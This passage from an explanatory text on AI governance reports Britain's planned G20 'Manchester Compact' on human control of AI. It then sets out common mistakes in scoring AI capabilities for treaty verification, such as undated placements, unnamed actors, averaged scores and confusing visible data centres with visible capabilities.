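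Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that people always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that year. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain is putting this effort ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

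Incident reports and safety checks are in the same category as notification and testing, so states would keep their models under the compact. It still faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting. Burnham has conceded that rules acceptable to both Washington and Beijing will not be easy to write, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), citing The Economist. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet sooner, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

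### Mistakes in using the map

Positions on the map can change, though some mappers treat them as fixed. Rockets and satellites changed places within a decade, and the compute needed for an AI capability can fall several-fold in a year. A mapper who doesn't date a placement and can't say what event would move it is treating it as fixed. A negotiator who relies on such a placement may write a threshold that is out of date before the treaty takes effect.

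Another mistake is scoring a capability's strategic value without naming the actor. Biological uplift is valuable to a group that wants mass death but not to most governments. This mistake usually shows up when two scorers accept the same facts but give opposite scores. Once each names the actor they had in mind, they often find that they agree on the scores and that the two actors need different agreements.

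A single score can also hide a range that matters. Suppose a rival's gain from cheating is either 1 or 9, outsiders cannot tell which, and the loss if caught is 1. Deterring the rival requires a detection chance above 50 per cent in the first case and above 90 per cent in the second. A mapper who averages the gain to 5 will ask for 83 per cent, which is more than necessary if the gain is 1 and too low if it is 9. Readers should therefore be wary of "medium" scores, and the mapper should be able to say whether the evidence points to the middle or to two extremes that were averaged.

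Mappers also mistake a visible site for a visible capability. A satellite can show a very large data centre but not whether the model inside is good at hacking. Readers can catch this error by checking the reasons given for the detectability score. If those reasons cover only chips, buildings and electricity, the score applies to a treaty on compute, and a ban on hacking models needs a separate, much lower score.
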